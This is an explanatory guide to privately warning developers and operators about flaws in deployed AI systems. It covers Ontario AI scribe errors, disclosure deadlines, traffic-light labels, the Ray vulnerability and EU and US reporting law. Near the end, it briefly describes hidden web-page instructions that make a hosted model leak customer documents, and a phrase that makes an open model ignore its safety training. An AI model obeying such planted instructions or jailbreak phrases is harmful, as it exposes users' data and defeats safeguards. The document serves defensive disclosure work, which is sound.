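# How to Warn Organisations Privately About Flaws in the AI Systems They Run

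## What a confidential alert is and who can act on it

A confidential alert is a private warning about a flaw in an AI system that people already use. It describes the flaw and proposes a response to those who can act on it. The sender may be an academic, a security researcher, a customer or an employee. The recipients may include the developer, which builds the model or product and can change it, and the operator, which runs the system in its own work. (EU law calls them, roughly, the "provider" and the "deployer".) The practice comes from computer security. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recount in *FLARE-AI* that software vendors and the people who find flaws in their products have spent three decades working out how to report weaknesses privately and repair them before attackers exploit them. They judge flaw reporting for AI to be decades behind.

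The AI scribes that doctors use in Ontario, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note, show how many people such a warning may have to reach. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave every bidding vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals from two provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, checked the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the evaluators' comments in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) and found that all 20 approved products had made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made things up, such as "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points,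 with no minimum, so a product could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

About 5,000 doctors in Ontario use AI scribes, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. These doctors and their clinics operate the scribes, and they need to know about a flaw because they can check each note while they still remember the visit. The vendors need to know because they can change the product. If a vendor built its scribe on another firm's model and the error starts in that model, that firm needs to know too. Supply Ontario runs the procurement, OntarioMD writes the guidance that doctors receive, and none of these parties can do another's part.

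The minister responsible for procurement answered that the errors arose in testing, not in visits with patients. Officials also had no reports of patient harm, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. The minister has a point, because two recordings per product cannot give an error rate for everyday use. The results also become outdated. Participants in a discussion summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) noted that the results apply to tools in use through summer 2025. The lack of reported harm is less reassuring, because a wrong drug name in a note looks like any other drug name, and a doctor who does not notice the error cannot report it.

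### Flaws, latent flaws and incidents

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. A flaw can exist without anyone intending harm and before any harm has happened. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second, usually with an attacker in mind.

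The scribe errors are a flaw in this sense, even though they involve no attacker. They are also a latent flaw, meaning one that exists in a system in use but has not yet caused harm that anyone has recognised.

In England, the same kind of error has reached a real patient's file. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a scribe that recorded demyelination, a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, for a patient whose scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning none. This is better classed as an incident, even if the patient spots the mistake before anyone acts on it, because a false diagnosis in a real file already breaches the policy that records be accurate. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counts 27 scribes in use, none of them regulated as a medical device.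 That seems inconsistent with the English guidance of April 2025, which told health-service bodies to use only scribes on the regulator's register of Class I medical devices, and which the Auditor General held up as a better example.

Whether anyone accepts a report can depend on how the flaw is labelled. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems, including forms from Anthropic and Google that cover vulnerabilities and two from OpenAI that cover vulnerabilities and safety incidents. If an AI scribe gets a drug name wrong, but there is no attacker and no patient is injured, the error does not fit neatly into any of these forms. The form that Longpre and colleagues built accepts reports in every category and sorts them by whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

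### The chain from developer to operator

Many operators' software sends requests over the internet to a model's developer, or to a cloud company that hosts the model, and gets answers back. The operator sees its own requests and the answers, and an outside researcher with an account can see much the same. Neither sees the weights (the numbers set by training), the standing instructions, the safety filters or the routing that decides which copy of the model answers. The flaw may lie in any of these, and only the developer can repair a closed model itself.

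A host, though, can also introduce or remove a flaw. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service lacks. Two other hosts, Together AI and Groq, run the same weights of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI discloses the numerical precision it uses. A flaw that appears through one host may therefore be absent through another, and if an alert names only the model, the recipient can't tell which hosts are affected.

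While it waits for a repair, the operator of a hosted model can take interim measures: switch off the feature that depends on the model, have a person review the model's output before a decision is made, or change supplier. It may also be able to pin a version, which means requesting one fixed version of the model by name. Five of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample document a way to do this. Pinning an earlier version can avoid a flaw that an update introduced, but staying on a pinned version also means missing any repair in the next update. A model can remain available through another supplier after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September. Nothing suggests that a flaw prompted the retirement, but if the model had one, Bedrock customers could have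 remained exposed to it after Anthropic's withdrawal.

A doctor who uses an AI scribe is further down the supply chain, because the model comes inside someone else's product. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT models, and notes that the maker of such a product may lack full information about the model in it. The operator may not know who supplied the model, and the supplier may not know where it is being used. When an AI agent calls on outside web services, the connection exists only while the task runs, and the service's provider may never learn of it.

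In this case the operator often sees the flaw first, in the finished output, but is the least able to explain it. The product maker can change the instructions it gives the model, the documents the model draws on and the filters on its output. A fault in the model itself has to go back to the model's developer. Schnurr argues that information should follow existing contracts, with each firm dealing with its own supplier, because a firm cannot make an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. He is writing about what EU law requires suppliers to tell the makers of high-risk systems, not about alerts, and corporate members of the think tank that published his work, including Microsoft and Apple, gave the series support or input. His practical point still applies to alerts, but a warning passed from firm to firm can stop at any of them.

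The operator of a finished product can do little except stop using it or check its output. OntarioMD told doctors to review the AI scribes' notes by hand, but nobody required them to confirm in the software that they had done so. Supply Ontario has since agreed to look into whether future contracts could make that confirmation mandatory.

An operator that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines can examine a flaw most closely, but also has the most work to do. It can log every request, rerun the same input against the same weights, and test a change before anyone relies on it. If it has the staff, it can retrain the model, add a filter or go back to an earlier copy without asking anyone. The developer may not know that this operator exists. The developer can publish corrected weights but cannot install them, so old copies, and many of the versions others have adapted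 from them, keep the flaw until whoever runs them acts. An alert sent only to the developer probably does the least good in this case. The roles can also merge. Schnurr notes that a customer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) may become the provider of the result.

### Why AI flaws are awkward to report

A conventional software bug usually belongs to a numbered version and comes with steps that reproduce it. An AI flaw may have neither.

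Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same input can produce a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. Hosting faults can be just as intermittent. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that degraded its hosted model Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Even when that bug was at its worst, a recipient who tried a sender's example once or twice could easily have seen nothing wrong. Longpre and colleagues add that a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states. The sender and recipient can therefore agree on what the model produced but disagree about whether it shows a flaw.

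The model may also change between when an alert is sent and when it is read. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored responses by xAI's Grok 4 to a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Through the website, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025, but from 70 to 75 two weeks later. Through the API, the channel that other software uses, the average was 24.8 both times. The paper attributes the shift to an unannounced configuration change, which is plausible, though xAI documented no change to the version or configuration. An alert based on the first round would have described erratic behaviour that was gone two weeks later, and a recipient who tested through the API would have missed the problem on both dates.

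How common this is depends on what outsiders can observe, which is little. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer among nine that lets outsiders confirm that the model now answering is the one in the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine explicitly flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. One person scored the developers and a colleague audited the evidence. The scores measure public documentation, so a developer with careful private records could still score badly. The developer may be able to use such records to look up which version answered a given request, provided the alert gives the time and the access route.

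Open weights do not protect an operator who rents a model from a host against changes to that model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes among 189 hosted models, 34 of them in models with open weights. Researchers sent each model hourly requests for more than four months and recorded the probabilities it assigned to its next word or word fragment, because a lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something has changed. The changes remain unconfirmed. Two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

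Flaws also transfer, so an input that defeats one developer's safeguards may defeat those of several others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models could share the weakness, so the finder has to notify each developer. It can also be hard to tell whether a flaw has transferred. When 17 of Ontario's 20 scribes miss details about mental health, for example, the cause may be a model that several vendors share or a weakness common to models of that kind, and the test scores alone don't show which.

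There may also be no patch for the operator to install. The developer of a hosted model can sometimes repair a flaw for every customer at once, which is an advantage over software that each customer must update, but customers often get no notice of the repair. Longpre and colleagues point out that a flaw in a hosted service may be impossible to reproduce once it has been repaired, which leaves little to examine. Retraining may also make a bad answer rarer without ruling it out. An operator's interim measure can then become permanent, as it has for the Ontario doctors who read through their notes.

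### How an alert differs from incident reporting and its neighbours

Organisations already exchange safety information in several ways, and people confuse them. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) distinguishes three of them by timing, direction, purpose and actors. The last column of the table below extends that comparison to the confidential alert.

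| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response | Confidential alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined window | Real time, once someone has identified an incident | Ideally before any recognised harm |
| Direction | Multi-directional | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on context | From the finder to those who can act, with replies |
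| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and remediation | Repair or containment of one particular flaw |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties | Finder, developer, product maker, operator, sometimes a coordinator who passes messages between them |

Like shared information, a confidential alert can be sent before the flaw causes harm. As in incident response, the sender asks a particular organisation to take a particular action. Unlike a public disclosure, the alert goes only to people who can do something about the flaw.

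The Forum represents large developers and lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members. It would generally leave near-misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandatory triggers produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. The argument has some merit, but it comes from companies that would have to file the reports. The Forum's voluntary channel began as a pilot among its members, and it does not include organisations such as a clinic that runs an AI scribe.

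One flaw can belong to several of these columns over time. Suppose a doctor reads an alert about her AI scribe, searches her records and finds a patient who took the wrong drug. The flaw has now caused an incident, somebody may have a duty to report it, and the vendor has to contain the damage. The Forum expects organisations to share less when sharing could itself trigger a duty to report, and the sender of an alert should assume that the recipient's lawyers will also consider that risk.

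## Choosing between a private warning and public disclosure

Anyone who finds a flaw in an AI system already in use can tell the developer, the operators or the public. Security researchers have long used a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it later, at a time agreed with those who must fix it. A confidential alert to operators follows much of this procedure. But researchers who use it assume that a fix will come and that operators can wait for it, and either assumption may be wrong for AI systems.

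### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Anthropic keeps a public record of the security bugs that its Claude models find in other people's software, and it shows the disclosure steps at an unusual scale. The bugs are in ordinary software rather than AI models, but the steps are the same.

The finder first sends a private report that describes the bug and, if possible, suggests a fix, and the recipient then acknowledges it. Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and that the maintainers (the people who look after the code) had acknowledged 3,635 of them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out a timetable, effective January 2027, under which the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer does not reply within 15 days.

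The recipient then validates the report by reproducing the bug and judging how serious it is. A finder can do part of this work in advance. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of Claude's findings and confirmed 94.2% as real, though 3,225 reports went to maintainers without this review.

Repair is the slowest step. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported bugs, about one in eight, though that share will probably rise because some of the reports were only days old.

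During an embargo, everyone who knows the details of a flaw agrees to keep them private until publication. When several organisations must patch the same bug, they agree on a common release date, because the first patch to appear would expose the others' customers. The publication is usually an advisory with a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Full technical details may follow.

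Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before releasing the details, and the sender of an alert could do the same. A hash is a short string computed from the text, and nobody can recover the text from it. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. A sender who never publishes the details could still use a hash to prove to a regulator what an alert contained.

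### Embargoes and their deadlines

An embargo needs an end date, because a vendor that can keep a bug quiet forever has less reason to fix it. Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, made 90 days the usual limit. CERT/CC, the vulnerability-disclosure coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, has long used 45 days.

Willis (2021) announced that Project Zero would withhold technical details for another 30 days if the vendor patched in time, so that users could install the patch. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team dropped this extra month in November 2026, mainly because language models help attackers find bugs and work backwards from a patch to the bug it repairs. Anthropic shortened its deadlines in the same week. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead left the timetable open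 by default, but OpenAI reserved the right to publish when it saw a public interest in doing so.

| Policy | Deadline if no repair exists | Wait after a repair | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | None; the date of the report alone decides | A separate Google policy applies |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest; 14 more on request if a fix is progressing | Generally 30 days before full technical details | 7 days, with 7 more if a fix is under way |
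| OpenAI, from June 2025 | None by default | Open | Open |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Project Zero ignores severity when setting dates, arguing that it changes a bug's impact on users but not the chance that attackers will find it (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*). That is true, but expected harm depends on both, so a sender with several flaws to report has good reason to set the shortest deadline for the most severe. The disagreement matters less for Project Zero, which says it reports only serious bugs.

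A sender should also find out what the recipient's channel allows before using it. Of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, nine allow public disclosure. Some recipients publish reports themselves. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports that are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn a reward of $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix, and the reporter can stay anonymous and propose edits.

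### What changes when the warning goes to operators

In coordinated disclosure, most operators learn of a flaw at the end of the process, from an advisory that also identifies the patch to install. A confidential alert reaches them near the beginning and has a narrower purpose. Coordinated disclosure is meant to produce a repair and a public record that others can learn from, while an alert is meant to get operators to protect the people who depend on their systems now, whether or not a repair is available.

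How much detail an alert should carry depends on who receives it. The developer needs the steps that reproduce the flaw, but an operator may need only the product's name, the sign to look for and what to do about it. A clinic with an AI scribe can act without the test recordings if it knows that notes sometimes name the wrong drug and that doctors should read each one before signing it.

Some warnings don't ever need to be published. If a flaw comes from how one hospital set up its system, the hospital can fix it, and nobody else gains much from the details, which may include patients' records. But if the warning stays private, other hospitals can't check whether they have made the same mistake, and outsiders can't tell whether the hospital fixed the flaw.

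The US government has built a similar private channel for software bugs that AI models discover. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse that validates reports, removes duplicates and passes the results to software vendors, system operators and government agencies. It doesn't seem to cover flaws like an AI scribe getting drug names wrong.

### Marking who may pass the alert on

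Security teams mark private messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share a message. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the protocol, and the current version, from 2022, has five labels.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals in the exchange |
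| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and among its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are a convention and do not bind anyone the way a signed confidentiality agreement does. A recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender.

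A restrictive label can stop a warning about an AI system from reaching the people who need it. If a sender marks an alert to a scribe vendor TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the vendor cannot tell the clinics that use the product. TLP:AMBER allows sharing with clients, but the protocol defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, which doesn't clearly describe a clinic that buys a scribe. That definition also doesn't cover the firm that supplied the vendor's model. The simplest remedy is to add a sentence under the label saying that the vendor may warn its customers and its model supplier. The sender can put the steps that reproduce the flaw in a separate message with a stricter label.

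Private sharing can also reach too few people. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected partners a model called Mythos to search for security bugs, and at first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed them to share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). Regulators had pressed for this in private because the programme excluded most financial supervisors, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

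### The case for secrecy

The argument for a private warning is that attackers learn of the flaw later and operators gain time to prepare.

Publication can help attackers. In April 2026 a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a Linux bug it had found with a one-hour AI scan. Within days, Iranian attackers were using the bug to hijack servers. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes the case in its report on the work of security analyst Himanshu Anand.

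But Anand himself concludes that secrecy no longer lasts. He reported a flaw that let shoppers buy from an online store for free, and the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn a published patch for React, a tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes. In another case, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors. Other people had independently found the same class of bug and published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

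One analyst chose these examples, so they can't show how often secrecy fails. Some broader evidence comes from Google, which now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023. That fits Anand's account, although duplicates would also rise if people sent more reports of every kind.

Flaws in hosted models differ from these bugs because developers repair them without giving customers a patch that an attacker could take apart, so Anand's 30-minute method does not carry over directly. But some AI flaws require no code analysis. If the finder triggered the flaw by typing an ordinary sentence, other people have probably typed something similar, so the sender should plan for a short embargo.

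Operators gain time from an embargo only if someone warns them before it ends and they can do something to protect themselves. Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, the vendor gets time to fix the flaw while operators remain unaware of it. This worked tolerably well while vendors usually met the deadline. Google said in 2020 that vendors fixed 97.7% of Project Zero's reports within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. That figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's one in eight, because Anthropic has sent thousands of reports to open-source projects and many are still new. But if repairs take longer, operators who don't know about the flaw remain exposed for longer.

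### The case for publication

Supporters of publication argue that it presses developers to repair flaws, lets users protect themselves and reaches operators whom nobody can identify.

There is reasonable evidence that public disclosure pushes developers to release patches sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information service. They estimated that disclosure raised by nearly two and a half times the chance that a vendor which had not yet released a patch would do so at any given moment. A second public data set gave consistent results. Vendors also patched severe vulnerabilities faster.

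Vendors responded more slowly to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not disclosed. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, suggests that CERT/CC's closer contact with vendors and its analysis of each bug may explain this. If so, some of the effect credited to publication may come from having a trusted coordinator, and someone giving a private warning can use one too.

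The study has limits as a guide to disclosing AI flaws. Its data cover 2001 to 2003, according to The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-examined them. It measures the release of patches, so it does not show that publication reduced harm. Publication may lead a vendor to patch sooner but also lead attackers to start sooner. The vendors in the data could also fix a flaw by writing a patch, while a developer that has to retrain a model may be just as willing to fix it and still take much longer.

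Pressure also does little for a recipient who is already overloaded. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change to shorter deadlines could push them to fix its bugs ahead of more severe ones, or lead some to stop trying. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". Vendors benefit from longer deadlines, but Anthropic's backlog of unpatched bugs makes the worry credible. A sender should therefore try to find out whether a slow developer is refusing or struggling, because a deadline is much more likely to work on a developer who is refusing.

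Whether users can protect themselves depends on what the sender publishes. In 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing that a flaw exists without giving its details. Willis (2025) announced that the team would publish the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a bug. It would withhold anything likely to help someone find the bug, according to TechRadar's *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before*. The early notice was meant to help companies that build on the affected product prepare for a patch.

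A notice like that would help a company with a security team more than it would help a patient. Patients can't do anything if they hear only that somebody has reported a flaw in the clinic's scribe, but if they know that scribes sometimes record the wrong drug, they can compare the note with the prescription. A limited public notice about an AI flaw should therefore tell people how to protect themselves, unless that advice would show attackers how the flaw works.

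### How a published flaw in Ray left operators unwarned

Publication does not always reach the unknown operators. The company Anyscale maintains Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many computers. The security firm Bishop Fox discovered a flaw in Ray in August 2023, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. It reported this flaw and others to Anyscale, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. In November Anyscale disclosed five vulnerabilities. It fixed four of them in version 2.8.1, TechTarget reports. For those four, a private report followed by a patch and publication worked as intended.

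The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, concerned the interface through which users submit jobs to Ray. The interface required no login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the machines. Anyscale refused to call this a vulnerability. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*, it described the missing authentication as a long-standing design decision, since it advised users to run Ray only inside a controlled network. It planned to add authentication later.

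The flaw was therefore public, but its catalogue entry included the vendor's objection. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* reproduces the entry, which notes that the vendor considers the report "irrelevant". In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers exposed to the internet. It argued that many development teams, and most of the scanning tools they relied on, had missed the flaw because the catalogue listed it as disputed. Oligo sells security products and made the count itself, and Anyscale said at the time that it had received no reports of exploitation. But attacks continued, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-8933 · Anyscale · Anyscale Ray* (2023) now records a botnet that spreads itself between Ray clusters.

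Anyscale's position was defensible as a statement about design, because operators that followed the documentation were not exposed. But many had not followed it, and arguing over whether the flaw was a vulnerability did not help them. They could have protected themselves on the first day, without waiting for a patch, by closing off the interface from the internet. They needed a plain message telling them to check whether it was exposed, and Anyscale could have sent one without conceding that the flaw was a vulnerability. Wiz dates the first attacks to September 2023, two months before publication. If that is right, the embargo did not keep attackers away from the flaw, and an early private alert to the operators Anyscale knew about would have been worth sending.

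### Four questions for the sender

The security deadlines above were designed for flaws that a vendor can patch. A sender who is considering warning operators as well as the vendor can ask four questions to decide how to proceed.

1. **Can outsiders exploit the flaw?** If they can, the sender should keep back the details that would help them. If they can't, secrecy prevents no attacks, and the only delay needed is the time to verify the finding and prepare those who must act.
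2. **Can the alert reach every operator?** If it can, private messages may do the work of publication. If it can't, the sender should plan to publish at least the affected product and the protective measure.
3. **Can operators do anything before a repair exists?** If so, they should hear at once. If they can do nothing useful, each extra recipient adds a risk of leaks for little benefit, and the sender should start with the developer and a deadline.
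4. **Is harm already happening?** If so, the sender should cut every delay to days. Where attackers are causing the harm, at least some of them already know the flaw.

The choice is hardest when outsiders can exploit the flaw, nobody can list everyone who runs the system, and those operators can do nothing until a fix is available. Publishing immediately would help attackers exploit the flaw but help few operators, so it is better to start with a private report and a firm deadline, unless attacks have already begun.

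A hosted model might reveal a customer's documents when it reads a web page containing hidden instructions. Outsiders can exploit this flaw by planting such a page. The developer can contact its direct customers, though it may not know who uses the products they have built. Operators can switch off web browsing immediately. The sender should therefore report the full details to the developer and ask it to send customers a warning that omits the wording of the hidden instructions. Once the developer has repaired the service, direct customers have no patch to install, so the usual reason for a 30-day wait largely disappears.

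A sender may also have reason to hold back the details if another host still runs the unrepaired version or the same instructions work on a competitor's model. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that transferable flaws make it riskier to report before a repair exists. They propose a coordination centre that would send each report to all affected parties, set a publication date and handle requests for more time. Without one, the sender has to agree on a date with each developer, and one developer's early announcement can expose the rest.

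The case for public disclosure is stronger when a model's weights can be downloaded. Suppose a certain phrase makes an open model ignore its safety training. Attackers can experiment on their own copies unnoticed, and nobody has a complete list of operators to warn. A short private period gives the developer time to prepare corrected weights or a filter that blocks the phrase, and lets the sender warn large operators they know of, such as a hospital group. After that, staying silent leaves all the other operators exposed. The public notice should identify the affected versions and explain how to get the filter. The phrase itself may need to stay private for much longer than the normal 30 days, because old copies will remain in use. Before releasing the filter, the developer needs to test that it does not contain the phrase in readable form.

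The Ontario AI scribes can do harm without an attacker or an exploit. The vendors and health bodies can reach most of the doctors, who can check their notes the same day. Harm may already be happening unnoticed, so the sender should warn vendors and doctors as soon as someone has verified the errors, and publish soon afterwards so that patients can check too. It may be worth delaying publication by a few days to remove personal data from the examples and let clinics prepare answers for worried patients. During a 90-day embargo, doctors would keep signing unchecked notes, and the delay would not keep any attacker out.

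## Legal duties to warn and protection for the sender

The laws below place duties on developers and operators, but none requires an outsider who finds a flaw to warn anyone. Many of these duties begin when the organisation learns of a problem, so a confidential alert can start a legal deadline for its recipient. The sender can also get into trouble if they broke a service's terms to find the flaw or an employer's rules to report it.

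The table shows the law as of December 2026. Under the EU AI Act, a system is "high-risk" if the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants, or if it is built into certain regulated products.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Trigger | Deadline | Confidentiality | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Developer tells distributors and, where applicable, operators; authorities too if people are at risk | Reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | Developer must correct immediately | Authorities must protect trade secrets | No: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
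| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Operator tells developer or distributor, and the authority, and suspends use | Reason to think that normal use of a high-risk system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Without undue delay | As above | No: same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developer tells the authority where the incident occurred | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | As above | Formally yes, but probably without effect until December 2027 |
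| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" tells the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | As above | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer tells the EU cybersecurity agency and a national response team | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours for more detail | Authorities can delay onward disclosure | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
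| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14(8) | Manufacturer tells affected users and, where appropriate, all users | As above | No fixed number of hours | None: the notice is for users | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests | Yes, since January 2026 |
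| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer tells a state office | Safety incident | 72 hours | Check the amended text | No: 1 January 2027 |
| Australia, planned law | AI company tells government and affected parties | Misaligned behaviour or cyber incident | Undecided | No bill yet | No: bill planned for 2027 |

### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 20 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring what the sender of a confidential alert asks for. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The article's text is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. An alert with good evidence could trigger the duty to act by giving the provider reason to think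 the system breaks the Act. If the system also puts people at risk, the provider must investigate the causes, working with the deployer if a deployer reported the problem.

Article 26(5) covers warnings in the other direction, from the organisation running a system to its provider. If a hospital learned from an alert that its emergency triage software ranks some urgent patients too low, it would have to tell the provider and the authority, and stop using the software. Few senders would dare to ask for that much. Such a strict duty may also backfire, since a hospital with no other quick way to sort patients has a motive to decide that the evidence doesn't yet give it reason to think the system poses a risk.

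Neither duty applies yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, postponed both duties until 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments. Those preparations were still incomplete in summer 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only five countries that had notified a contact point for the Act without reservation: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. An operator in another country that wanted to report early might not have known where to send its report.

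The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The most natural reading is that nobody has to file a serious-incident report before December 2027. The European Commission published draft guidance on the article in September 2025 but had still not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote.

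Once it takes effect, Article 73 will do little for latent flaws because it covers serious incidents, where the system has already led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. While investigating a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This gives anyone who reports a flaw in a hosted model some protection against a repair erasing the evidence.

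The only incident duty in the AI Act with practical effect today is in Article 55, which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The article does not require them to tell the companies that build on the model.

An AI scribe that writes down the wrong drug would probably fall outside most of these duties. Medical note-taking is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so a scribe would count as high-risk only if it were part of a regulated product that needs an outside body's assessment. A scribe vendor in France could therefore receive a careful alert about drug names in 2028 and have no duty under the Act to pass it on to any clinic.

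### Exploited vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act is narrower but already applies in part. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software supplied on the EU market. Its reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms, and most of its other obligations start on 11 December 2027. According to Jones Day (2026), the reporting duty extends to products that were on the market before that date, so the age of the software does not exempt a manufacturer.

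Active exploitation triggers the duty to report. According to the law firm Freshfields, this requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. TechTarget reports that a manufacturer that learns of such evidence has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller account, and that the Commission expects it to update its reports as its investigation advances. A manufacturer may therefore react much faster to an alert that includes a log of a real attack than to one that describes a theoretical attack, though it will want to check the log first.

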